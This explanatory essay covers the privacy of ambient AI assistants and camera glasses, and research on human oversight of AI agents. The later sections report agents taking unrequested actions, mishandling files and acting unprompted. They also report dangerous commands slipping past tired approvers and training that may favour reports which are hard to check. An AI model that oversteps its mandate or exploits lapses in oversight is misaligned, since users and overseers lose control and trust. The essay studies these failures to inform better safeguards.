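Wake words fail too. In 2025 Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle a US lawsuit from people who said Siri had recorded them after mistakenly detecting its wake phrase. Apple denied wrongdoing.

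Once the remark passes the filter, software transcribes it and labels who spoke, perhaps by comparing the voice with stored samples. Unless the device can do this on its own chip, it sends the audio or the transcript to the company's data centre. A language model there may infer something nobody said, such as that the neighbour has cancer. Other software saves a note under the man's account so that on Tuesday the assistant can suggest he ask how the biopsy went. By then the company may hold an audio clip, a transcript, a note and backups of each.

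People may also hear the recordings, because companies pay staff and contractors to correct transcriptions and grade answers. Bloomberg reported in April 2019 that Amazon workers in several countries listened to Alexa recordings, and Amazon confirmed that staff reviewed a small sample. In February 2026 the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported that contractors in Kenya who labelled data for Meta had seen footage of people undressing and using the toilet, recorded by Meta's glasses. Meta acknowledged that contractors sometimes review what people share with its AI.

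If a company trains a model on a recording, deleting the recording later doesn't reverse the changes to the model's parameters. Police may also seek recordings, as they did from a suspect's Echo during a murder investigation that began in Arkansas in 2015. Amazon resisted until the suspect agreed to their release, and prosecutors later dropped the charge. Courts can also block deletion. For several months in 2025, a judge in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI required the company to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted.

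Controls vary by product, but the man in the kitchen would typically have these:

| Stage | What he can see | What he can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer | Whether the microphones are on | All of it, with a mute switch |
| Trigger | A light or a tone, if he notices | Little, except by muting |
| Transcription and cloud processing | Often a history in a phone app | Often the storage, seldom the sending |
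| Inferred facts and memory | A list of notes, if the maker provides one | Single notes, by deleting them |
| Human review | Nothing while it happens | Often future reviews, through a setting |
| Training | A passage in the privacy policy | Sometimes future use, but not past training |
| Legal demand | Perhaps a notice from the company | Little, unless he deleted the data earlier |

The neighbour has none of these controls. He can look for an indicator light, ask the man to mute the speaker, or decide not to share his news.

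### The owner, the household and the visitor

The owner has the most information at risk, since the device hears him every day and can read his email. He also chose the product, benefits from it and holds the password. His consent is weaker than it looks, because he gave it during setup and couldn't have known what he would say in front of the device two years later. He can still change his mind and unplug it.

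A wife can unplug an assistant her husband set up, but if the account is his, he may be able to read what she told her sister while he was out. This can happen even if the company has kept every promise about security, because the person she needs protection from is the legitimate user. A better password would keep other people out, but not him. Someone planning to leave a violent partner would have to think about this every day, though a couple who trust each other may never think about it.

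Children can't meaningfully consent to being recorded. A speaker installed when a boy is four could hold notes on his tantrums, his schoolwork and his first girlfriend by the time he leaves home. In 2023 Amazon paid $25 million to settle US government allegations that it had kept children's Alexa recordings indefinitely and had failed to delete all the transcripts when parents asked. One remark produces several copies, so deleting the recording may still leave a transcript.

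A bystander is recorded less often than the people who live with an assistant, but has the fewest ways to find out about it. A neighbour who visits six homes with six different assistants would have to learn what each one records.

### The neighbour's biopsy

It isn't obvious what is wrong with storing the neighbour's news. If privacy meant secrecy, the neighbour gave it up when he spoke. If privacy meant consent to the terms of service, the man's agreement would be enough, even though the news is the neighbour's.

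The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offers a better test in her theory of *contextual integrity*, which holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from. *Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) summarises these norms as governing both what people may reveal and how far others may pass it on. The norms depend on the setting, the roles of the people involved and the *transmission principle*, meaning the terms on which one person passes information to another. For example, a patient who tells a doctor about a lump expects the doctor to keep it confidential. The doctor may share the same information with a surgeon but not with the patient's employer.

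The kitchen conversation takes place within a friendship, and its transmission principle is confidence. A contractor who hears the clip is outside that friendship, so the flow breaks the norm. An insurer who buys the inference about cancer breaks it more seriously. The note is harder to judge, because few people would object if the man had written "ask about biopsy" in a paper diary. A note that only he can read, and that makes him a more attentive friend, seems to respect the terms on which he heard the news.

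But a diary's manufacturer can't open it, and a diary never speaks. Suppose the neighbour's daughter drops in on Monday morning and the assistant announces that her father's biopsy is today. The assistant has broken the neighbour's confidence, even though no data has leaked to a company, advertiser or thief. A human friend would have kept quiet, but to do the same the assistant must know who mustn't hear, which the neighbour mentioned only in passing. A reminder on a phone screen would at least have reached only the user.

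Nissenbaum judges a new flow of information by whether it serves the purposes of the setting as well as the old one did. This is her answer to the possible objection that a theory built on expectations would seem to approve of listening speakers once every kitchen had one and visitors expected it. Friends share medical news to get sympathy and practical help. If they held back in front of the speaker, the friendship would work less well, however ordinary the speaker had become. The European Data Protection Board, the joint body of European regulators, predicts something similar in its *Statement on Smart glasses*, adopted on 13 October 2026. It warns that people who might be filmed may change their behaviour and become less spontaneous. It also notes that some glasses have microphones good enough to pick up conversations that the wearer isn't part of.

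### What bystanders want

Wang and colleagues surveyed 525 people in mainland China to measure how far bystanders and wearers of camera glasses disagree. Of these, 293 answered as bystanders and 232 as current or potential wearers. Everyone considered the same six scenes, including a street, a hospital and a gym.

Bystanders' concern averaged 5.07 on a seven-point scale and wearers' averaged 4.59, a fairly small gap that suggests wearers share much of the concern. The two groups disagreed more about what should follow, with bystanders wanting more control over sharing, and more say before recording began, than wearers were willing to give. The gaps were among the widest for recording in a gym full of strangers, which wearers still rated slightly above the midpoint for reasonableness.

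Between 52 and 80 per cent of bystanders said they would avoid the camera, depending on the scene. Between 26 and 51 per cent would ask the wearer to stop, and no more than 13 per cent would complain to anyone in authority. In most scenes only 10 to 15 per cent would accept being recorded, but in a work meeting 35 per cent would. The meeting figure is worrying because colleagues probably mind being recorded at least as much as strangers do, but may find it harder to object.

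Wearers who were more familiar with the glasses worried less about other people's privacy, but bystanders' level of concern was about the same regardless of their familiarity.

Respondents were reacting to imagined scenes, and people often put up with things they say they would resist. The bystanders came from university mailing lists, more than 80 per cent of the sample had a degree, and only 23 per cent of the "wearers" had ever used such glasses. The survey was also about cameras in glasses, and a smart speaker in a friend's kitchen is harder to avoid than a stranger wearing them in a shopping centre. The visitor would have to leave the room or raise an awkward subject with the host.

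### Bans and lawsuits

The public argument so far has mostly been about Meta's glasses. On 22 September 2026 Reuters described a worldwide backlash (BNN Bloomberg, *From smart glasses to AI pins*, 2026). Several British venues had restricted the glasses, including Wetherspoon, one of the country's biggest pub chains. A later Reuters list, in The Express Tribune's *Countries weigh banning smart glasses over privacy concerns* (2026), covers restrictions up to 19 November. Courts in England and Wales prohibit Meta's glasses, Oslo banned smart glasses in schools in August, and Norway's government plans to propose a temporary ban in parks, museums and other public places. New York's state courts have required visitors to hand over smart glasses since 20 July, a rule that covers 1,240 courts according to Constantin (2026), in *Smart glasses privacy reckoning*.

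Some of these bans are weak evidence of concern about AI, since English courts already restricted photography and British cinemas that limit the glasses are worried about piracy. A pub chain's ban on a popular product is stronger evidence, because it risks annoying paying customers.

By early October, more than 70 people who had bought Meta's smart glasses or appeared in their recordings had sued the company over intimate and sensitive images, according to The News International's *Smart glasses face bans over privacy concerns* (2026). Dutch consumer groups sued Meta that month for allegedly breaking privacy law, and InternetUA's *Регулятор у Нідерландах закликав не купувати розумні окуляри з ШІ* (2026) gave 26 November as the date of a preliminary hearing. On 24 November, the German consumer federation vzbv announced a suit against Ray-Ban, arguing that the online shop doesn't tell buyers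 they may be legally responsible for data the glasses collect about others. None of these lawsuits appears to have produced a judgment yet.

The Dutch data protection authority (AP) went further than most regulators on 19 November, when it advised consumers not to buy AI camera glasses for general use after testing six pairs. Privacy was only part of the reason. Leudal.nieuws.nl's *AP raadt aankoop AI-camerabrillen af* (2026) reports that, during a simulated resuscitation, one pair repeatedly told testers that an ambulance was coming, though nobody had called one. The AP also advised venue owners to ban the glasses in their house rules. It can fine companies for misusing personal data, but it cannot ban the product by itself.

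A pub can refuse entry to someone wearing smart glasses, but a smart speaker is already in the room when a visitor arrives, so it can't be kept out the same way.

### Amazon's missing setting

The main dispute about speakers was over a little-known Amazon setting, "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which let some Echo owners keep the audio of their commands on the device. Amazon withdrew the option on 28 March 2025. SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out* reports that the company said it did so because it was adding generative AI features to Alexa that rely on its cloud. Amazon moved the affected customers to "don't save recordings", according to The Washington Times (2025). Their audio now goes to the cloud, and Amazon deletes it after answering the request.

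The change affects what people say after "Alexa" and anything the device picks up by mistake. The device still detects its wake word locally, so ordinary conversation should stay in the buffer. Critics sometimes overstate the change by describing it as the end of private listening at home.

Amazon defended removing the setting by saying that fewer than 0.03 per cent of customers used it, UNB reports. But the setting was available only on three Echo models and only to US customers who used English, so if Amazon counted all its customers, most of them couldn't have chosen it. People also rarely change default settings, even when they would prefer a different one if asked. Although the figure is good evidence that few customers would notice the loss, it is weak evidence that few would mind it.

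According to The Conversation's *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will be sent to Amazon* (2025), customers who refuse to let Amazon save their recordings now lose Alexa's personalisation features.

### Lights, blurred faces and encryption

The first glasses from Google's partnership with Samsung go on sale on 10 December 2026. On 12 November, Shahram Izadi, who leads the work, published the company's privacy commitments in *Designing for privacy on intelligent eyewear* (2026). The commitments include most of the defences that makers of sensing devices rely on.

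The most visible safeguard is a light that comes on when the wearer takes a photo or video for the gallery. Sensors should detect a covered or damaged light and block the camera, and Google has good reason to add them. *The Dutch data protection authority's tests of six AI camera glasses* (2026) reports that only one of the six pairs had a light that stood out from some distance in everyday conditions. With a sticker over the light, all but one pair kept recording, although the manufacturers had said this shouldn't be possible. Stickers made for this purpose sell online in China for as little as 2 yuan. Meta announced in July that its glasses would disable the camera if someone tampered with the light.

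Even a working light is useful only if the people who see it know what it means. Sara Geoghegan of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, points out in EPIC's *Fast and Company* that the light is small and not everyone knows what it signifies. In Wang and colleagues' survey, 41 per cent of bystanders and 35 per cent of wearers thought such lights sufficient, and 72 per cent of bystanders wanted a sound as well. European regulators also favour adding signals, and Telecompaper's *EU privacy board calls for smart glasses to make clear sign* lists bright lights, sounds and voice cues among their suggestions.

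A light on a camera is informative because it is usually off. On a speaker that senses all day, or on the always-on "super-sensing" glasses that Constantin says Meta is testing, a light that tracked the sensors would always be on, so making it brighter wouldn't help. The neighbour could tell from it that the device was running, which he may already know, but not whether it had saved the remark about his biopsy. A more useful signal would come on only when the software saved something, and anyone in the room could cancel the save.

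Google will also redact bystanders' faces before its Gemini model processes a picture. KSL's *Google knows smart glasses have a privacy problem* explains that this applies only when the wearer asks Gemini about a scene, not when they save a video. Redaction therefore makes it harder for the AI to identify strangers, but doesn't stop the wearer from filming them. Izadi says Google has no plans for facial recognition. Redacting faces wouldn't help the neighbour, whose privacy depends on what he said. Directional microphones that favour the wearer's voice address his problem more directly, but an assistant designed to learn from kitchen conversation has to pick up both speakers.

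Google encrypts data on the glasses and on its way to the phone or cloud, which protects it from thieves and eavesdroppers who don't have the key. The model still needs readable data to answer a question, so the wearer has to trust the company at that point. Google's Private AI Compute is a specially protected environment for this kind of processing, but Pogorelec (2026), in *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them*, notes that it hasn't reached the glasses yet. Encrypting data on its way to the cloud also doesn't stop an intruder who controls the camera. The AP found that several of the pairs it tested let somebody nearby connect without the owner's login and take pictures.

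Processing everything on the device would remove the most risk, since the company can't review, train on or hand over what it never receives. It would do less for a wife whose husband reads the assistant's history. A company can also withdraw local processing after people have bought the product, as Amazon did.

Google promises more than most of its rivals. It says it won't use the camera data for training or to target advertisements, and it bans apps that identify faces in real time. But Pogorelec treats the tamper detection, the face redaction and the focus on the wearer's voice as design intentions, and advises testing them before allowing the glasses near sensitive material. That seems a sensible way to treat any manufacturer's claims, given the AP's experience with stickers.

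Some of the remaining protection depends on buyers, who must promise not to film people without permission. Google may disable the glasses of anyone who breaks that promise, but the person filmed first has to find out. Google has considered sending an alert to the phones of people near a pair of glasses, but its product director, Juston Payne, told CNN that this could leave them thinking "What am I meant to do now?" The reason, according to Calli Schroeder of EPIC, is that someone may not feel safe confronting a stranger, or may not want to confront their boss.

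Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they asked ten pairs, each made up of a researcher or designer and an experienced user, to assess twelve protective technologies. Markers or gestures that tell a camera to stop give bystanders some power but make them responsible for defending themselves. Automatic blurring requires no effort from bystanders, but they can't tell whether it has worked.

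### When memory is the product

*Data minimisation* means collecting only what a stated purpose requires and keeping it no longer than necessary. This is easy for a timer, which needs only a number of minutes and can delete it when the time is up, but much harder for an assistant whose purpose is to learn about its owner.

Nobody knows in advance which facts will matter. The VisionClaw wearer could ask his glasses to save a conversation already under way only because the system had been keeping it. The remark about the school closing at noon seemed like small talk until the closing clashed with a dentist's appointment. An assistant that kept only obviously useful information would have discarded the remark.

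Storing text costs so little that a company saves almost nothing by deleting it. If a household talks for two hours a day at 150 words a minute, it produces 18,000 words, or about 110 kilobytes of plain text. A year of that comes to roughly 40 megabytes, about as much as ten phone photographs. Companies also have a reason to keep the text, because a detailed memory discourages customers from moving to a competitor. That memory is useful to anyone who wants to influence what those customers buy.

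Deleting an assistant's notes after a set time would restore much of the privacy, with a moderate loss of usefulness. Suppose an assistant makes 50 notes a day. After a year it would hold 18,250, but if each note expired after 30 days, it would never hold more than 1,500, or about 8 per cent as many. If three quarters of its useful reminders drew on notes less than a month old, the owner would lose a quarter of the benefit. These numbers are invented, but recent facts probably do account for most of the help with errands and appointments. The owner could also mark a few facts to keep permanently, such as his son's allergies.

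Another common compromise is to delete the audio quickly and keep only the notes. This protects the privacy of people's voices and background sounds, but it makes oversight harder because nobody can check the notes against the recording. If a note says that the neighbour has cancer, nobody can go back and hear that he only mentioned a biopsy, and the assistant might treat its guess as a fact for years. The best answer may be to store less, by saving what people said and leaving out what the software concluded.

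### Recording law in the United States

In the United States, the federal Wiretap Act generally allows someone to record a private conversation if at least one participant consents. About a dozen states, including California and Florida, require everyone's consent, at least when people could reasonably expect the conversation to be private.

Lawmakers wrote these rules with phone taps and hidden microphones in mind, and they are hard to apply to a smart speaker. While the man is talking to his neighbour, his own consent may be enough under federal law. If he goes upstairs to find his keys while his wife and the neighbour keep talking, the one-party rule no longer covers the recording unless one of them has agreed to it. California law would probably have required the neighbour's consent from the start. A device that only buffers sound for a wake word is easier to defend legally than one that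 transcribes every conversation, because it arguably records nothing until somebody speaks to it.

Other laws cover particular kinds of data. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face, and lets individuals sue. A visitor to an Illinois home could therefore have a claim if a company used its speaker to collect his voiceprint without his consent. Federal law requires a parent's consent before online services collect personal information from children under 13, and this was one of the laws behind the Amazon settlement. The parent who bought the speaker can consent for their own child, but probably not for a visiting friend.

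### Data-protection law in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) focuses on data rather than conversations. It applies to any information about an identifiable person, and a company needs a legal ground to process that information. The rules are stricter for health information, where a company usually needs explicit consent, and the neighbour has not given it.

An exception for purely personal or household activity may well cover the man who keeps a diary of his own kitchen, but it doesn't cover the company that processes the recordings for him. According to the AP's guidance, filming other people is almost always illegal outside household use, and the exception ends when the footage is published or widely shared.

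The main dispute is how to divide responsibility between the maker and the owner. Rijo (2026), in *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers*, reports the regulators' view that manufacturers can't leave these duties to their customers. This seems right, since a wearer can't redesign the light or find out which company's server receives the pictures. In the AP's tests, one pair sent data to China although its privacy statement named Singapore. But the October statement is non-binding guidance, as B.T.'s *EU-råd vil gøre smartbrillers optagelser mere tydelige* (2026) notes.

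Germany also bans devices especially suited to covert recording. Its market regulator considers glasses with an indicator light to be outside the ban, which seems lenient given the tests with stickers. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, has asked for the ban to cover any device technically able to record unnoticed, with exceptions for uses that help disabled people. So far, this is only a request about a draft law.

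EU governments support changes to the GDPR that could make it easier to train AI on smart glasses footage. Soares (2026), in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*, writes that the proposals would explicitly recognise "legitimate interest" as a ground for training, which lets a company process data without consent if its interest outweighs the person's. They would also remove an unconditional right to object. Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain want a common EU position on smart glasses, while the European Commission's executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen has expressed confidence in the existing rules.

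Under those rules, the neighbour can already ask a company what it holds about him and, in many cases, have it deleted. But he would first need to know that the note exists and which company made the speaker. Because the note is in another man's account and may refer to him only as "the neighbour", he might also have to give the company his name, his address and perhaps a sample of his voice before it could find the note.

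## Do users stop checking what the assistant does?

The man in the kitchen can open his assistant's list of notes at any time and delete the wrong ones. He will probably do this in the first week, but after six months without a problem he may not remember where the list is.

*Automation complacency* means checking an automated system less because it has usually been right. *Approval fatigue* means approving requests without reading them because there have been so many. Designers can easily cause one while fixing the other, since users may become complacent if the assistant never asks for approval and fatigued if it always does. Both can happen with any agent that keeps acting on someone's behalf, including one on a phone. An ambient, screenless assistant gives users more to check, because it takes actions nobody requested and its constant sensing picks up remarks it can mishear. It also lacks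 a screen, which is the easiest place to check.

### Twenty errors and one discovery

Suppose an assistant takes 40 actions a day and gets 1 per cent of them wrong, while its owner checks one action in 20 at random. In 50 days it takes 2,000 actions and makes 20 errors. The owner checks 100 actions and finds one error on average. The chance of finding none is 36 per cent (0.95 to the twentieth power).

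To him, about 99 of those 100 checks were a waste of time, so he cuts back to checking one action in 100. Over the next 50 days there is an 82 per cent chance that he finds no errors, which seems to prove him right. Only seeing errors could persuade him to check more, and he has to check to see them. Even if a bad software update tripled the error rate, he would have a 55 per cent chance of finding none in those 50 days.

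He found one error in his first 100 checks, and could have worked out the true error rate from that. But he is more likely to remember that the assistant made one mistake in seven weeks, when it actually made 20.

Checking less can still be sensible. If each check takes 30 seconds, checking all 2,000 actions takes nearly 17 hours, or 50 minutes for every error found. That time is worth spending to catch a wrong dose of medicine, but not a wrong item on a shopping list. However, a long run of correct shopping lists may lead the owner to check the medicine less carefully too.

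Serious errors may also be harder to spot. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about ways agents had behaved unexpectedly. Users rated the failures they considered more severe as harder to notice. People who had experienced a failure thought it was easier to notice than did people who could only imagine it. These are opinions, and a failure may seem severe partly because it is hard to notice. But the second result fits the arithmetic, since someone who has never caught an assistant moving the wrong appointment doesn't know what to look for.

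### Bored operators and busy pilots

The problem predates language models. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes chemical plants and power stations where engineers install a computer because it controls the process better than a person, then ask a person to check that the computer is working properly. Bainbridge cited studies showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Some managers tried to enforce attention by making operators keep a log, but Bainbridge noted that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

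Operators also lose skills they no longer practise, yet they have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual. A good control system can make this worse by compensating for a developing fault until the fault is too big to control. Bainbridge concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously", but a talking assistant tends to fail in ways that are hard to notice.

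Ten years later, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) measured the effect. In four half-hour sessions on a simple flight simulator, forty people steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for malfunctions. They were supposed to catch any that it missed. For some people, the routine detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were much worse than the others at noticing its failures.

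The important comparison was between steady and changing reliability, so people may relax even with a mediocre assistant if its performance is consistent. The effect also depended on people having other work. When their only job was to watch for malfunctions, they did it very well, and the routine's reliability made no difference. This is a problem for ambient assistants, which are meant to help people while they do something else.

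### Checking without finding

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied the same problem with an agent that writes code. One of the researchers is Pattie Maes, who defended delegation against Shneiderman in 1997.

They began by interviewing 12 regular AI users about times they had accepted an AI's work without looking closely. Some had done so deliberately, because they were in a hurry or the task didn't matter much. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others realised only later that they hadn't been checking. One person's AI had cited an article that didn't exist, which they said "snapped me out of it".

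The team then gave 36 people six short programming tasks each. Everyone had to use the agent and get its code through an automatic test, and the team warned them in the instructions that the test covered only basic functions. In two of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it contained a mistake that made the test fail, with a comment pointing to the problem. In the other two, the mistake was silent, so the code broke a written requirement but still passed. In one of these, the agent was supposed to keep a running total of someone's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds.

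People fixed 28 (39 per cent) of the 71 silent mistakes for which the researchers had a result. They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those (79 per cent) they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the mistake.

Most of them had tried to check, as the researchers found by tracing how far each attempt got:

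| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some check beyond the compulsory test | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the mistake | 35 |
| Recognised the mistake from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

The largest drop came at the second stage, where in 23 cases people ran only a general check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. Exposing the refund mistake took a targeted check, such as entering a charge followed by an equal refund and seeing whether the total came to zero. In five cases people had the evidence but didn't recognize what it meant. People fixed the other two mistakes without a targeted check.

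The seven advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the silent mistakes in their tasks, compared with 17 per cent for the six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no significant difference. People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the mistake and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time was presumably spent repairing the code.

After the first three tasks, the researchers showed everyone how well their solutions had worked. The share of silent mistakes fixed then rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second. People were no more likely to do an extra check, but their checks were better targeted. Practice may explain part of the gain, but it is also what one would expect if the problem is that people usually don't see the errors they miss.

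A visible failure seemed to have a much shorter effect. When a silent mistake came immediately after a task with a failed test, people fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The second group had just six people, so the result is only suggestive. If it is right, a single success can undo the effect of a visible failure, and an assistant with a 1 per cent error rate has about 99 successes for every failure.

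The detection rate ranged from 8 per cent on the hardest task to 75 per cent on the easiest, so the overall figure of 39 per cent shouldn't be taken as a general rate. Participants also had unusually good reason to be suspicious, because two thirds of the agent's first attempts were wrong. On the other hand, one participant said the tasks felt too unimportant for much effort, and people might try harder with their own money.

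Professionals take similar shortcuts. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that some developers treated test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. But they also did much of their oversight in advance, by limiting what an agent could do and planning the work with it, so counting how often people inspect the finished result understates how much they oversee the agent.

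A better display doesn't necessarily help people find more errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people reviewing the work of an agent that operates a computer missed small errors with large effects, even with a detailed list of its steps. With a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final answers were not meaningfully more accurate. Adding a screen to a kitchen speaker would therefore let users check its work, but they might still miss errors.

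### Lost vigilance or better judgement?

The best evidence from real work over several months comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyses the use of the company's coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the setting. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent.

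Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so that finding may not indicate complacency. New users stopped it in 5 per cent of turns and experienced users in about 9 per cent, where a turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops.

Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise differently as they gain experience. New users who approve every step have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. Usage by Anthropic's own staff gives some reason not to worry about less frequent checking. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If an agent improves that much, people who check as often as before are probably wasting some time.

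The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". They interrupt 9 per cent of turns, nearly double the 5 per cent for less experienced users, but that still leaves 91 per cent uninterrupted. An interruption isn't always a sign of vigilance, either. In Anthropic's breakdown, 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, 17 per cent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent came because the person had received enough help to carry on alone. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may set harder tasks, which need more human input.

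The published interruption rates can't settle the dispute because nobody counted the errors that got through. Suppose, for simplicity, that every interruption catches an error. If the agent goes wrong in 6 per cent of a new user's turns and the user interrupts 5 per cent, they catch five errors in six. An experienced user with harder tasks who interrupts 9 per cent of turns would catch only half the errors if the agent went wrong in 18 per cent of turns, but nine in ten if it went wrong in 10 per cent.

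### Ninety-seven yeses in a hundred

Six months later, Anthropic published figures that make approval, at least, look like a weak safeguard. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission. The figure alone doesn't show that users are careless, because a careful person would also approve 97 per cent if only 3 per cent were objectionable.

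The company therefore had an outside firm run a study with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on a coding task and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary request on their screens. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. About 17 per cent refused when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent did when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

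The testers weren't working on their own files, so they had little to lose. Those who got through 50 requests may also have been hasty from the start, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue. Anthropic had a reason to publish, since it was announcing that an automatic check would replace most of these requests by default. But even if people caught three times as many such commands when working on their own files, they would still miss well over half.

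The same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. Some of those rejections must have been matters of taste, because a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command does. But people clearly still exercise judgement, and they seem to do so when they can understand what they are agreeing to.

Other research on programmers supports this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had allowed actions to go ahead without a prompt, which some people do to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases the prompt gave the user too little information, for example by naming a program without showing what it would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns against reading repeated approval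 as growing trust, since it may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to finish the work.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides the evidence closest to a household setting. In the study, 113 people without a professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved actions one at a time. A second group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. In a third group, a model reviewed each action.

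People who set their own rules blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than people who approved everything individually, even though they had an average of 10.9 requests to answer instead of 18, which one would expect to make them less tired. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and they usually approved the requests that followed. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, users had personally approved 133.

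The group with fewer requests approved more of the overreach, so tiredness can't explain that result. Setting some rules may have made people feel that the dangerous actions were already dealt with, although the study wasn't designed to isolate the reason. Some participants may also have been happy with an action they hadn't asked for, as the man in the kitchen was when his appointment was moved. But the result suggests that asking people fewer questions won't by itself make them read the ones that remain.

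### Does overseeing an agent wear out the overseer?

So far, the evidence shows people paying less attention to a system they could still check if they tried. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) are more pessimistic. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, they argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people gradually lose the ability to check.

The argument is that a person using an agent has to pursue their own goal, approve requests, follow a plan that may change, and foresee side effects, all while the agent produces material faster than anyone can read it. People cope by relying on quick signals, such as how fluent an explanation is. They also get less practice at the task itself, so they become worse at recognising a bad result. As the agent improves and fails less often, they become less prepared for a serious failure.

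Mitchell and colleagues add a step that Bainbridge couldn't have foreseen. If a company trains its next system on approvals, and tired people approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will favour confident, skimmable reports that are even harder to check, whether or not any developer intends it.

They answer three objections. The first is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that search engine users judge the page they get back, whereas agent users have to authorise actions while a longer plan is under way. They also think agents are changing too quickly for people to learn where they fail. The distinction is good, but the evidence that the harm is large is weaker. It includes developers' own accounts of losing concentration and a study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI, which is a very different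 task from supervising an agent.

Mitchell and colleagues partly accept the objection that better explanations and records will solve the problem, but they argue that people seldom read explanations closely and may trust a system more because it provides them. The display that made people faster and more confident but no more accurate is an example. Mitchell and colleagues also think organisations must manage fatigue with measures such as breaks and rotation. A household can't easily do that because it has nobody to take over from a tired parent at night.

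The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once developers have trained AI systems to reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has yet shown this, that a system flexible enough to serve many people will sometimes face conflicting wishes, and that training on the ratings of inattentive people could make matters worse. The point about conflicting wishes applies to a kitchen, where a husband and wife may want different things from the same speaker.

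It is harder to answer the more limited objection that software can do some of the watching, even if it may not make oversight unnecessary. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands that testers nearly always approved. But checking for dangerous commands doesn't show whether the man wanted his appointment moved. Somebody also has to notice when the check stops working, a problem Bainbridge raised about alarms.

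The claim that overseeing AI makes people worse at overseeing it also goes further than the evidence. Most of the studies Mitchell and colleagues cite are about people who let AI do a task, and they would lose practice whether or not they supervised the AI. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people with more experience of agents were no worse at fixing silent mistakes, though a study of 36 people could easily miss a moderate effect. Skilled programmers in the study did find far more mistakes than beginners, which supports part of the argument. If relying on agents makes people less skilled, they will probably get worse at checking the agents' work.

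### From the programmer's screen to the kitchen

Almost all of this evidence comes from people at screens, and most of it from programmers. Some of their difficulties would be worse at home. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works, and Anthropic describes software as unusually easy to supervise for this reason. A user who asks an assistant to move a dentist appointment has no equivalent test. They could ring the surgery to confirm the change, but that would take about as much effort as moving the appointment themselves.

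When an assistant acts unprompted, the user also has no request to compare with the result. The people in *Looks Fine to Me* had a written list of requirements and still missed most of the silent mistakes. The man never asked for his appointment to be moved, so he has to work out what he would have wanted and then, without a screen, judge from one spoken sentence whether he got it.

Approval by voice may also become a reflex sooner than approval on a screen. Saying "fine" is easier than reading a request and clicking a button, and it is a polite way to end an interruption. Nobody would put up with hundreds of spoken requests a day, so designers will probably make a smart speaker ask rarely. Users would then become complacent rather than tired of approving requests.

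The skills at risk are different too. Programmers worry about forgetting how to program, but people who use an assistant are more likely to lose track of their own week than to forget how to ring a dentist. Bainbridge described operators who came to work a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for what the plant was doing before they took over. A man who keeps his own diary knows without looking that Friday morning is bad because his wife has the car. After a year of leaving the diary to the assistant, he may not know this, and so may see no problem with an appointment on Friday at 9:30.

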